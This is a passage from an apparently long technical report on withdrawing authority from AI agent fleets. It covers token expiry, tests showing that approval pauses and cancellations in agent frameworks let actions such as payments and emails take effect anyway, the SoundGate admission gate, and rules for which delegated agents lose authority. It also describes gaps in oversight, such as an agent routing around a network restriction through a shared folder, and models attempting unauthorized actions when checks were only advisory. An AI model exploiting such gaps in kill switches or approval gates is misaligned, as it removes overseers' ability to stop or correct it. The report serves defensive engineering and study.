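A 30-second token with no messages exposes up to 80 calls every time. Five-minute tokens with fairly reliable messages therefore do better on average and need a tenth as many renewals, but their worst case is almost eight times as bad. This suggests short lifetimes for D's payments, where one bad case could be very costly, and longer ones for price lookups.

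Several designs already combine expiry with revocation. The Cloud Security Alliance's version pairs five-minute tokens with commands to revoke a single token or all the tokens for an agent, a task, or an entire delegation. It also ties each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Ganesan would keep such keys in secure hardware, out of the model's reach, and issue short-lived access tokens that work only with the right key. The software that manages the keys would subscribe to Shared Signals and destroy them after a revocation at the identity provider. The agent could then get no new tokens, and any token it still held would be useless without its key. Ganesan has not built a full implementation.

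In Deochake's protocol, a parent can also tell its children to shut down gracefully by broadcasting a special heartbeat. Children that miss it still lose access when their last ordinary heartbeat gets too old. To fit the protocol into OAuth, Deochake suggests access tokens that last 24 hours and relies on heartbeats to end them sooner. During the changeover, a gateway that doesn't yet check heartbeats would accept a token for the whole day, so the manufacturer should keep its tokens short-lived until every gateway checks heartbeats.

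## Does a paused or cancelled run stop acting?

Tests of widely used agent software show that a run can do something irreversible while the operations manager is deciding whether to approve a deposit, and can make more payments after she cancels it. Trust in approval gates and kill switches depends on the assumption that neither will happen.

### Four promises

Khan's *Stop Means Stop* turns an operator's expectations into four promises:

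1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, the run has no further effects.

Khan judges each promise by when an effect happens, such as the moment the software hands an email over for delivery. A cancelled program can therefore keep computing without breaking the fourth promise, as long as it doesn't affect the outside world.

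Khan infers these promises from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points". Framework developers never published the promises as a specification. The failures below are gaps between what an operator would probably expect and what the software does, and some may be deliberate design choices.

### How an action gets past a pause

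Frameworks save time by running independent branches of a task together. Suppose records agent C reaches a step with two branches. One requests approval for a $4,000 deposit, and the other emails the supplier to confirm the order. In LangGraph, this happens:

1. LangGraph starts both branches.
2. The payment branch reaches its approval gate and stops.
3. The other branch sends the confirmation and finishes.
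4. LangGraph returns control to the application, which shows the payment request to the manager.
5. The manager notices the new bank details and rejects the payment, but the supplier already has the confirmation.

The manager can't prevent this by answering faster, because the email leaves before she sees the request. Khan showed this with a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Changing the length of the pause made no difference.

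The developer put a gate on the payment and never asked LangGraph to hold the email, so the software is arguably not at fault. But a manager could still believe that the whole run is waiting, and Khan found no framework documentation warning that parallel actions continue during an approval pause.

### Results for six frameworks

Khan wrote small test programs for six frameworks, with no language model involved. Each program logged its effects, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure. The cancellation tests distinguish asynchronous tools, which regularly hand control back to the framework and can be interrupted when they do, from blocking tools, which keep control until they finish.

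| Framework and version | Do parallel actions wait during a pause? | Does resuming avoid repeats? | Does cancelling prevent later effects? | Does a timeout prevent later effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | No | No | Only with asynchronous tools | No |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | No | No | No | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | No | Yes | Not with blocking tools | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | No | Yes | Only with asynchronous tools | No |
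| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | No | Yes | Only with asynchronous tools | Yes, and it refuses to set a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no gate before an action | Not tested | No | No, and the caller has to wait past the deadline |

All five frameworks with an approval gate let a parallel action through. This breaks the second promise as well as the first, because a person can't reject an action that has already happened. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause to test.

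The other columns show that better designs are possible. Three frameworks avoid repeating work, and the OpenAI SDK rejects a timeout setting that it can't enforce. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in run timeout in these versions, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as many developers would.

To check that the parallel leak was not a quirk of the test programs, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had one approval gate and up to three actions with effects. The result depended entirely on where an action stood in relation to the gate:

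| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate on the same path | 0 of 363 |

A developer can use this result directly. If C's confirmation comes after the payment's gate, LangGraph will hold it until the manager decides.

### How often the leak would happen

The framework tests show what can happen when a plan contains parallel actions, but how often it happens depends partly on how often models produce such plans. Khan gave four models three tasks likely to trigger the leak and ran each task 100 times per model through LangGraph.

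| Model | Runs that leaked | Runs that leaked with an external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of the 1,200 runs leaked. Every time a model requested the sensitive action alongside another call, the action took effect during the pause. With GPT-4o, 121 of 300 LlamaIndex runs and 143 of 300 LangGraph.js runs also leaked, so LangGraph's Python scheduler is not the only cause.

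These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Khan chose the tasks because they produced parallel calls, and put the approval on one branch of the workflow and the sensitive action on another. In the models' own plans, the other calls were harmless lookups. A developer who required approval for the sensitive tool itself would have held that tool and let only the lookups run. The experiment therefore measures how often models make parallel calls, in a workflow built so that the sensitive action could run without approval.

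Khan's own counter-evidence also supports this. It comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines, written by other researchers. In 431 turns where GPT-4o or Claude used tools, the models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 turns with a sensitive action, and Claude never did.

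However, an agent may request changes in parallel when a job involves independent actions, such as paying a supplier and confirming the order. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each had two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, and the model requested both together in all 500 runs. The official solutions to τ-bench suggest that such jobs are fairly common, since 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

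GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks. Newer models may make parallel calls more or less often. This uncertainty matters less for a fleet, because an orchestrator can start several workers in parallel regardless of how often each model makes parallel calls. The framework results don't depend on the model.

### Fixes and later tests

Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 direct reports of these kinds of failure from other people. Five involved parallel approvals, six involved repeated work and two involved cancellation. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, but the reports don't confirm that it has harmed anyone outside a test.

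LangGraph's developers merged a fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but a request to handle several pending approvals properly was still open in July. Until that is fixed, putting separate gates on C's payment and confirmation may cause new trouble, because a branch with two pending approvals can run again after a person answers only one.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Airlock*, using LangGraph 1.2.16. They gave one agent faulty output, waited for an alarm and counted the harmful effects after it. LangGraph's block-and-resume control prevented them in only 6 of 18 runs. Cancelling the whole run prevented them in all 18 but discarded healthy work still in progress. The results show that pausing remained unreliable in a newer release, but they don't replicate Khan's parallel-branch test, because other agents may already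 have read the faulty output when the alarm sounded.

### Actions that happen twice

LangGraph can repeat an effect after an approval because it restarts the interrupted step. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK avoid this by saving and reusing completed work.

Even if a program saves its work, a crash during the save can make it repeat a finished task. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which the program could record that it had moved to the next step before it recorded the result of a finished task. When the program crashed at the same point on two machines, it repeated the task's external effects on only one of them. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and LangGraph's public tracker has three proposed fixes.

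Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions too. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, LangGraph's rollback prevented harmful effects after the alarm in all 18 runs and eventually completed the healthy tasks, but it repeated 25 external actions. Repetition is harmful for actions such as paying a deposit, though not for ones such as turning on a lamp.

After a crash, software often can't determine whether an action took effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends recording an action before it starts. If the harness crashes before it records a result, it should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before trying again. For a deposit, C would check with the payment company whether the order exists.

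### Why cancelled work carries on

Most cancellation is cooperative, so the running code has to check for the request and stop itself. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on a harness for tool-using agents, gives a typical example. When someone cancels a task, the harness passes a cancellation token to the tools that support one. Unlike tokens that carry authority, this one is only a signal, and a tool that never checks it will keep running.

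Blocking tools cause trouble because frameworks often run them on worker threads, separate lines of execution within the same program. Suppose C calls a payment function that waits ten seconds for the bank, and the manager cancels after two:

1. The framework stops waiting for the payment function and reports that it has cancelled the run.
2. The worker thread is still inside the function, because Python has no safe general way to end a thread from outside.
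3. After ten seconds the function completes the payment, although no one is waiting for the result.

A timeout can fail in the same way. JavaScript has a similar problem even without worker threads, because its abort signal notifies code of a cancellation but cannot interrupt an operation that does not respond to it.

Separate processes are easier to end than threads, but the stop signal still has to reach the right one. Joshi pressed the stop key during a 30-second command in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials. When Joshi killed the harness itself, the command stopped too, in all three trials. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which even ending the parent process might not have been enough. Stop signals reached the agent but not the scientific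 simulation it had started, which ran in its own session. The developers fixed this by signalling every process descended from the agent.

A stop can also fail if an old approval request stays on screen after the manager cancels, because a late click on "Allow" may run the action. Joshi therefore recommends withdrawing open requests and testing a stop at each stage of a run, including while a tool is working, while an approval is pending and while the harness waits to retry. Testing only an idle agent would miss these failures.

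### Cancelling work at another company

Cancellation is less certain when the work runs on someone else's computers. Callers can request cancellation through both the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which lets agents hand tasks to one another. Zhu and Wang point out that neither protocol guarantees that the work has stopped. In MCP, a task's recorded status may differ from the actual state of the work for a time. In A2A, the receiving agent attempts to cancel the task but may not succeed.

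The protocol does not promise that a cancellation will succeed, because payment agent D could not keep that promise in every case. D can easily drop a request that it has not accepted. Once D has queued the payment or passed it to a bank, its company may need to cancel work in several systems, and the payment may already be final. C should therefore treat the reply it receives as information about the request, and the manufacturer still has to ask whether the payment went through.

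Zhu and Wang compared cancellation with a fence, a barrier where actions take effect that rejects every later action under retired authority. In a small simulated test, both runs that used only cancellation accepted an action that was already scheduled. So did a run that withdrew the authority at its source but had no fence. Both runs with a fence rejected the action. Installing fences across several providers is harder.

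Successfully cancelling one agent may not stop others from acting on its output. When Zhan and colleagues used A2A to cancel an agent after it had produced faulty output, they prevented later harmful effects in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read the output and went on to act on it. Cancelling every agent prevented these effects in all 42 runs but preserved none of the work at risk.

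### Would a more reliable workflow engine help?

Companies already run long business processes on durable execution engines, which record each completed operation so that a process can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on a well-known engine, Temporal (server version 1.31.2).

When Khan shut down the worker program and had a new one rebuild the run from its history, Temporal reused the recorded result instead of repeating the action. But a parallel action still took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and timed-out work could finish after its deadline.

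In Temporal, whether a cancelled job stopped in time depended on whether it sent heartbeats, which are progress messages whose replies tell the job about a cancellation. These are unrelated to the credential heartbeats in Deochake's protocol. A blocking job without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same job with heartbeats stopped in time.

Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation and timeout behaviour and never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. The practical result for an operator is the same either way. Moving to a durable engine prevents repeats, but the manufacturer would still have to build its own barrier for pauses.

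### Serialize, leak or check outside

Khan argues that a step containing an approval gate and a parallel action can work in only three ways:

- **Serialize.** The framework makes the action wait until a person has decided.
- **Leak.** The action takes effect during the pause.
- **Check outside.** Something outside the step's schedule, called an admission point, holds the action until it has permission to proceed.

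The argument assumes that branches in the same step can run at the same time and complete their effects independently. It also assumes that the gate suspends only its own branch, and that no decision is possible until the framework returns control to the application. Under these assumptions, the action either waits or leaks. If it waits, the cause is either the step's own schedule or something else.

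Some systems do not meet these assumptions. The agent supplied with τ-bench keeps only the first tool call from each turn, so it has no parallel actions that could continue during a pause. A framework could also suspend every branch when one reaches a gate. But a branch that has already started might act before it is suspended, unless the framework uses an admission point that checks for a pause immediately before every effect.

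The argument is sound but does not settle the choice. Serializing may add very little delay, because only actions with effects have to wait. C could look up prices and bank details in parallel, then hold the payment and confirmation until the manager decides. The delay is more of a problem when a step contains unrelated work, such as an urgent order from another supplier that would wait for the same approval. Serializing also does not prevent a blocking tool from finishing after a cancellation.

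The admission point could also be built into a framework, as long as it stays outside the step's schedule. Khan prefers a separate process because it can serve several frameworks, and the operator does not have to wait for each developer to release a fix.

### How SoundGate works

SoundGate is Khan's version of such a gate. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code called a wrapper sends SoundGate the run's name, a key identifying the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

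1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this action for this run, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval and has none, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. If a worker thread continues after a cancellation, the gate refuses its next request under rule 1. The thread may keep computing, but it can't start another action through the gate.

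The key must stay the same when a run repeats an action. "Deposit for order 4471" would work. If the software creates a new key each time, SoundGate can't detect the repeat and will allow a second payment. If two different deposits share a key, SoundGate will block the second one, which is inconvenient but safer.

SoundGate holds individual actions and lets the rest of the run continue. In C, if the manufacturer marks only the payment as needing approval, SoundGate will release the confirmation immediately. The manufacturer has to recognise that the confirmation must wait too, and either mark both actions, which gives the manager two decisions to make, or arrange the work so that the confirmation follows the payment.

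### What the gate costs

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and nothing leaked through it in the 1,200 live runs. It also kept working under adversarial input. Khan then ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench with the gate and automatic approval. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes and delayed each by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, which no user would notice in a task that typically took about 38 seconds.

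Stronger protection against crashes adds delay. If SoundGate saves each decision to disk before replying, the median delay is about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Running three synchronised copies keeps the gate available if one fails, but with a simulated 10-millisecond network delay, the median rose to 21.5 milliseconds per action. That is still short compared with the time a model needs to choose its next action.

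The larger drawback is that work stops when SoundGate is unavailable. A tool that can't reach it must refuse to act, because otherwise an outage would remove the protection. Khan tested a separate timer that rejects a held action if nobody responds by a deadline, and SoundGate then refused a late approval.

The gate can't recall an action it has released. If C receives permission to pay and the manager cancels a moment later, the payment may still go through after she sees the cancellation. This leaves a small gap in the fourth promise. Some actions also take effect in stages, and each stage needs its own check. For example, a company may reserve money on a card and collect it later. If a person rejects the collection, the reservation remains until someone removes it.

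The evidence for SoundGate comes from its developer. Randomised tests and a model checker, which examines every possible sequence of events in a simplified model, found two bugs during development, one of which could have released the same action twice. Khan fixed both and published the tests, which makes independent checking easier. Zhan and colleagues cite SoundGate but did not test it.

### Every action has to reach the gate

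All of SoundGate's results depend on complete mediation, which means that every tool that can affect the outside world must be wrapped. Finding all of those tools is harder than writing the wrapper, which is 22 lines of Python and did not require Khan to change any framework's source code. If C has a second payment function that someone forgot to wrap, a cancellation won't stop it.

Khan supplies a program that searches code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls inside third-party libraries or calls that the code assembles while running. Models can also create gaps by inventing tool names, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs in one test. A harness that sends unknown names to a general-purpose tool must wrap that tool as well.

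The operating system can provide a stronger guarantee. Khan ran the five Python frameworks with a network restriction that let each tool's process reach only SoundGate. When an unwrapped tool tried to contact an outside service, Linux blocked the connection. With this restriction, a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of an unapproved payment. The restriction doesn't cover files or memory that the process shares with other programs, so an agent could still leave an instruction in a shared folder that another program carries out. Khan tested separate Linux restrictions that block those routes, but has not tested equivalents on other operating systems.

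In the example fleet, the manufacturer could put SoundGate in front of every request from C to D. The gate could then hold a deposit, refuse a repeat and block new requests after a cancellation. D's company would need its own gate to stop a payment D had already accepted, and the manufacturer would have to trust that company to use it.

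## Which agents should lose authority when one grant is withdrawn?

A gate that blocks a cancelled run leaves every agent's grants in place. To end the authority behind agent A's deposits, the operations manager has to withdraw a grant, and the gateways then have to identify which agents the withdrawal affects. This is hardest for C, which works for two managers, and for D, which depends on C but belongs to another company.

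A rule for deciding which agents lose authority can fail in two ways. Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work by removing authority from agents that should keep it. Under-revocation is a security failure in which agents keep authority they should lose.

### Four rules and their uses

Suppose both managers let C pay approved suppliers, and either manager's permission is enough. The operations manager now withdraws the grant from A to C, written A → C. Four rules give different results:

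| Rule | Who loses authority | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cascade: everything from C downwards | C and D | Every agent has one parent, or C may have absorbed harmful instructions |
| Organisation-scoped cascade: everything from C downwards that the manufacturer can see | C | The whole fleet runs inside one organisation |
| Node revocation: every grant C holds | C, and D because it depends on C | A thief has C's key |
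| Edge revocation: only agents with no valid path left to a root | Nobody | One working relationship ends, and the agents are still trustworthy |

The tree cascade is the simplest option, and it is correct when every agent has a single parent. It is also a sensible precaution if A has been reading forged emails, because C may have picked up their instructions and could follow them while working for B.

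Organisation-scoped revocation matches how most administrative tools work. Liu and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, where deleting a permission affects only one section of the installation.

If C's key is stolen, the thief can use the grants from both A and B. The manufacturer should therefore use node revocation, withdrawing both grants and issuing new ones under a new key. Edge revocation would withdraw only A's grant and leave the thief with B's. It suits the ordinary case in which A's project ends and B still needs C.

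### The 2001 classification

Database designers faced these choices long before AI agents existed. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, describe a classification that Hagström and colleagues published in 2001, based on methods already in use in database systems. It has three dimensions:

| Dimension | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
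| Propagation | Local: only the named holder loses authority | Global: those it authorised can lose authority too |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from other parties stay | Strong: grants from parties who depend on the revoker go too |
| Resilience | Delete: the grant goes, but someone can issue it again | Negative: a ban overrides the grant until someone lifts the ban |

Two options in each of the three dimensions make eight kinds of revocation, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. In an example from Cramer et al., an employee who moves to another post should lose a permission, but the colleagues he authorised should keep theirs. If he abused the permission, they should lose theirs too.

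If the operations manager is replacing A with a newer planning agent, she can use a local revocation, which cancels A's authority and reissues A's grant to C in her own name. If A has been passing on forged requests, she needs a global revocation.

Dominance matters when an agent has a second source of authority. Suppose the manager had also authorised a scheduling agent, which gave A a separate permission to pay. After a weak revocation, A could still pay using that permission. A strong revocation removes it too, because the scheduling agent's authority also comes from the manager. Neither kind affects B's grant to C, which comes from the finance manager.

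### Finding the agents with no path left

In *VERA*, Liu and colleagues give the edge rule an exact form. Let G be the delegation graph for one permission and R the set of edges that someone has withdrawn. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that have an unbroken line of grants from a root. The agents that should lose authority are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

The symbol "\" means "without". An agent belongs to T if it had a path before the withdrawal and has none afterwards. For A → C alone, the calculation is:

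- reach(G) = {A, B, C, D}
- reach(G without A → C) = {A, B, C, D}, because C and D still have a path through B
- T is empty

A tree cascade would remove C and D, so it over-revokes by two agents. If both A → C and B → C go, the answer changes:

- reach(G without A → C and B → C) = {A, B}
- T = {C, D}

A cascade that covers only the manufacturer's own agents would reach C but not D. The other company's gateway could then keep accepting D's authority even though no manager still backed it.

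The result depends on how precisely the manufacturer defines each permission. If the fleet records deposits and invoices as separate permissions, the graph for deposits has only one line, from the operations manager through A and C to D. Withdrawing A → C then stops C and D from paying deposits, but both can still pay invoices. If the fleet records a single permission to "pay suppliers", no agent loses authority after the same withdrawal, and C could send the forged deposit under B's grant.

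### Withdrawing several grants at once

A system that handles individual withdrawals correctly can still fail on a batch. Suppose both managers withdraw their agents' grants to C in the same minute, and two servers each process one request using the original graph. The first server finds that C still has a grant from B, and the second finds that C still has one from A. Each returns an empty set of agents that should lose authority, so the combined set is also empty, even though the two withdrawals together leave C and D with no authority.

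Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, using 39,991 batches of two to four grants. Combining the answers for individual grants missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of batches per graph. It missed an average of only 0.24 agents per batch, and at most five. They drew the batches from grants leading into shared agents, where the problem is most likely, so the percentage would probably be lower for batches chosen at random from a whole fleet.

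The system can avoid the error by applying the formula to the whole set R, as VERA does, or by processing withdrawals one at a time and updating the graph after each. In the example, removing A → C first gives an empty set, and then removing B → C from the updated graph gives C and D. The second method needs a single agreed order of events, which is hard to maintain when several organisations keep copies of the graph.

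Operators most often withdraw grants in batches during emergencies, when they have the least time to check the result. They withdraw many grants together when they shut down a project or learn that a parent agent's key has been compromised.

### How often the simpler rules go wrong

Liu and colleagues compared the rules on running software, using 25 combinations of workflow and input that they built in LangGraph. Thirteen had an agent with more than one parent, and eight had an agent shared between organisations. They ran each combination 20 times, producing 500 traces, and then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single grant.

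| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge revocation | 100% | Nowhere, because it defines the right result |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | It removed the shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent remained |
| Organisation-scoped cascade | 49.0% | It missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed into another organisation |

Node revocation also removed the shared agent in all 320 cases.

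These figures give little evidence of how often the rules would fail in real fleets, because Liu and colleagues constructed the workflows, and the number of shared agents they included largely determined the scores. The 20 repetitions test whether the software behaves consistently but add no new fleet designs. When each of the 25 combinations counts equally, the tree cascade removes too many agents in 46.9% of withdrawals (95% interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

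They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In 31 of these, at least one step had several parents, so sharing also occurs outside their own tests. They could apply the formula to only 18 of the graphs because the rest contained loops. In those 18, the tree cascade gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the edges. But the graphs show only which steps can follow which, and a step can follow another without receiving authority from it.

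The tests provide stronger evidence against using one rule for everything than for using VERA everywhere. If an agent has one parent and stays inside one organisation, all the cascades give the same result, so the manufacturer can use the simplest. The manufacturer needs the full calculation for C and D.

### Evidence another company can check

D's company has no reason to trust the manufacturer's word about who has lost authority. A mistaken or dishonest message could cut off a healthy customer or leave a retired grant in use. VERA lets the company check the result for itself, using four kinds of signed record:

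- **Grants.** The organisation that runs the parent agent signs each one.
- **Acceptance lists.** The organisation that runs the child signs a complete list of the grants the child has accepted.
- **A roster.** The participating organisations sign a list of every agent that has authority under the permission.
- **A withdrawal log.** Each signed checkpoint includes the number of entries and a digital fingerprint of the log's history, so nobody can later shorten or replace a log that others have seen.

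Suppose the manufacturer withdraws both grants to C and reports that C and D lose authority while A and B keep it. D's company checks the report in this order:

1. It finds a signed, unbroken path from a manager to A and another to B.
2. It reads C's acceptance list, which contains only A → C and B → C. The log shows that the manufacturer has withdrawn both.
3. It reads D's acceptance list, which contains only C → D. That grant still stands, but it comes from an agent on the list of those losing authority.
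4. It confirms that the two groups together match the roster, with no agent in both.

Suppose the manufacturer had withdrawn only A → C and left B → C out of its report to make C look cut off. The check would fail at the second step, because B → C is on C's acceptance list. If the manufacturer had left D out of the report, the roster would reveal the omission. VERA rejected all 260 reports with missing grants in the LangGraph replay, and all 500 withdrawals signed by someone without the right to make them.

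For 2,000 agents, the prototype took about 2 milliseconds to calculate which ones should lose authority and 464 milliseconds to verify the evidence. A gateway does this once for each batch of withdrawals and saves the result, so agents do not wait for it on every call.

With 2,000 agents, the evidence was still 69% of the size of the complete signed graph, so D's company would learn a good deal about the manufacturer's internal arrangements. The roster may be the hardest part to maintain, because the organisations have to agree on a new version whenever an agent joins or leaves.

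VERA also cannot show that the company has received the latest withdrawals. Delivery is a separate problem, which expiring credentials partly address. VERA also assumes that no organisation signs two contradictory acceptance lists. Liu and colleagues leave both problems to other systems.

### When one parent is not enough

All of VERA's results assume that an agent should keep its authority as long as one parent survives. That is reasonable for looking up a supplier's address, but many companies require two people to approve a large payment. If C needs grants from both A and B, withdrawing A → C should remove authority from both C and D. The tree cascade would do this, but VERA's formula would let both agents keep their authority.

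Other payments may need grants from any k of n parents. If the rule is two of three, C can continue after losing one grant but not after losing two. The manufacturer should trace each grant back to its root and count independent people rather than parents. Otherwise, if A and the scheduling agent both act for the operations manager, she could meet a two-parent requirement alone.

Zhu and Wang do this by recording the smallest sets of root grants that are sufficient for each piece of work. With a director as a third possible approver, C's rules might look like this:

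| Rule for C | Smallest sufficient sets | If the operations manager withdraws her grant |
|---|---|---|
| Either manager | {operations}, {finance} | {finance} remains, so C can continue |
| Both managers | {operations, finance} | No set remains, so C loses authority |
| Any two of three people | {operations, finance}, {operations, director}, {finance, director} | {finance, director} remains, so C can continue |
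| Both managers, or the director alone | {operations, finance}, {director} | {director} remains, so C can continue |

The method tests every rule the same way, by crossing out each set that contains the withdrawn grant and checking whether any set remains. Its weakness is the number of sets, which is already 252 for a rule that needs any five of ten people.

Zhu and Wang also record, for each task, the set that C is using. Without that record, C could stay in the fleet because of the finance manager and keep doing the operations manager's work. In their protocol, C can move a task to a surviving set only after a new authorization decision, and the task must stay the same. D does not inherit the change from C. The question of when a revocation is complete includes what happens to work already under way when the grant ends.

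A rule that requires several approvers has to keep applying after the grant begins. *Overlaying Governance* includes grants that need approval from several parties, but its design checks the approvals before admitting the grant and has no general way to recount them afterwards. If one of two approvers withdrew a month later, the operator would need another mechanism to detect that the grant no longer met the rule.

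A harmful act can also require two grants, even if no written rule says so. Bucci and colleagues warn that a delegate can combine several grants to do more than any one of them was meant to allow. If A's grant let C change bank details and B's let it pay invoices, C could redirect a payment only while it held both. Withdrawing either grant would prevent this, although C would remain an authorised agent.

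The manufacturer could avoid most of these complications by running two copies of C, one for each manager, and asking D's company to do the same with D. Every agent would then have one parent, and a tree cascade would always be exact. In Zhu and Wang's single-parent design for self-modifying agents, withdrawing an ancestor's authority removes every descendant that depends on it, and a descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent root. Separate copies cost more to run, and they are truly separate only if they share no credentials or memory.

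### Same permissions, different histories

A list of what each agent may do today is not enough to work out who should lose authority tomorrow. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show this with pairs of histories that look identical until a withdrawal. Leaving B aside, suppose C's permission to pay came about in one of two ways:

- In the first history, the operations manager authorised A, and A authorised C.
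- In the second, she did the same but also authorised C directly.

In both histories, A and C can pay, and the lines of authority connect the same people and agents. When the manager withdraws her grant to A, C should lose its authority in the first history and keep it in the second, but a gateway that stored only current permissions could not distinguish the two histories.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the root authorises the first of N agents, and each agent authorises the next. Adding a direct grant that skips ahead in this chain does not change who can reach whom, but it can determine who keeps authority after a later withdrawal. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind, and each can be present or absent, so at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different histories look the same, which is 64 for four agents.

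The record is still small. A system needs one bit for each possible grant from one agent to another, so 100 agents and one permission require about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. Limiting the number of parents an agent can have saves space, but it also removes the alternatives that let the agent keep its authority when one grant is withdrawn. The practical difficulty is keeping the record correct, especially if a language model has to do it.

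Choi and colleagues tested models on constructed pairs of histories and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly for both histories. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it saw the full history. It got none right from a 256-token extract, but no system could have done better, because the two extracts in each pair were identical.

A second test was fairer to models that rely on their own notes. Qwen and Gemma, two families of openly available models, received events in small batches and kept a running record of who had authorised whom. The space allowed was large enough for a complete record.

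| Source of the information | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

An agent's memory is therefore a poor place to keep a delegation graph, and software outside the model should maintain the graph and enforce the resulting permissions. In a further test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where the authorization check was only advisory, and none did in the set where a gate enforced it. The gate did not improve the model's decisions, and it would have been no more reliable than the record it consulted.

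### Keeping a withdrawn grant from returning

A grant that depended on a withdrawn one can take effect again later. If the manufacturer withdraws both grants to C, the grant C → D may stay on file even though D can no longer use it. Choi and colleagues distinguish systems that keep such dormant grants from those that delete them. If a system keeps them, a manager who gives C a new grant for an unrelated job could unintentionally restore D's authority.

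VERA's formula removes only the edges in R, so C → D stays in the graph, which makes a mistaken withdrawal easy to reverse. After a security incident, the manufacturer should delete dormant grants such as C → D or add them to R, and then ask each agent's parent to authorise the agent again.

After a grant is deleted, someone can issue a similar one the next day. The negative revocations in the 2001 classification are meant to prevent this. The operations manager could ban D, and the ban would override later grants from any agent whose authority depends on her.

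Bans are hard to implement safely when several people issue them. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found that the 2001 definition sometimes gives an agent access even though every chain of authority leading to that agent includes someone who has banned it. A corrected definition fixes this, but it makes deciding whether an agent has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph.

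Limiting the length of delegation chains keeps the problem manageable. With n agents and chains of at most m steps, the time needed grows roughly as n^m. For 100 agents, that is on the order of a million operations for three steps and ten billion for five. The computation is faster still if the agents must form a tree, but the manufacturer could not require that while C has two parents. Bans are therefore practical in a fleet with short chains. If agents can delegate without a limit, the operator may do better to delete grants and control who can issue new ones.

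## When is a revocation complete?

Working out which agents should lose authority does not take it away from them. Suppose the operations manager withdraws her grant at noon. The manufacturer's server records the change immediately, and D's gateway starts refusing payments under the grant at 12:02. But the gateway let one payment through at 12:01, and the bank carries it out at 12:05. The manufacturer could call the revocation complete at noon, at 12:02 or at 12:05, depending on its standard:

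- **Recorded:** the issuer has marked the grant as withdrawn.
- **Enforced:** every gateway refuses requests that depend on the grant.
- **Closed:** nothing more can take effect under the grant.

The issuer can confirm the record on its own. To confirm enforcement, the manufacturer needs a response from every gateway. To confirm closure, it needs evidence from the systems that move money or send emails, some of which belong to other companies. A record may be enough for price lookups, but for payments the manufacturer needs to know when money can no longer leave.

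### Six stages from record to effect

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues assume that an issuer sends a signed notice to receivers, and that each receiver passes it on to a group of gateways. They divide the notice's path into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The manufacturer's server marks the grant as withdrawn |
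| C1 | The sender has saved a signed notice in its queue | A notice for D's company is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | A server at D's company replies that it has accepted the notice |
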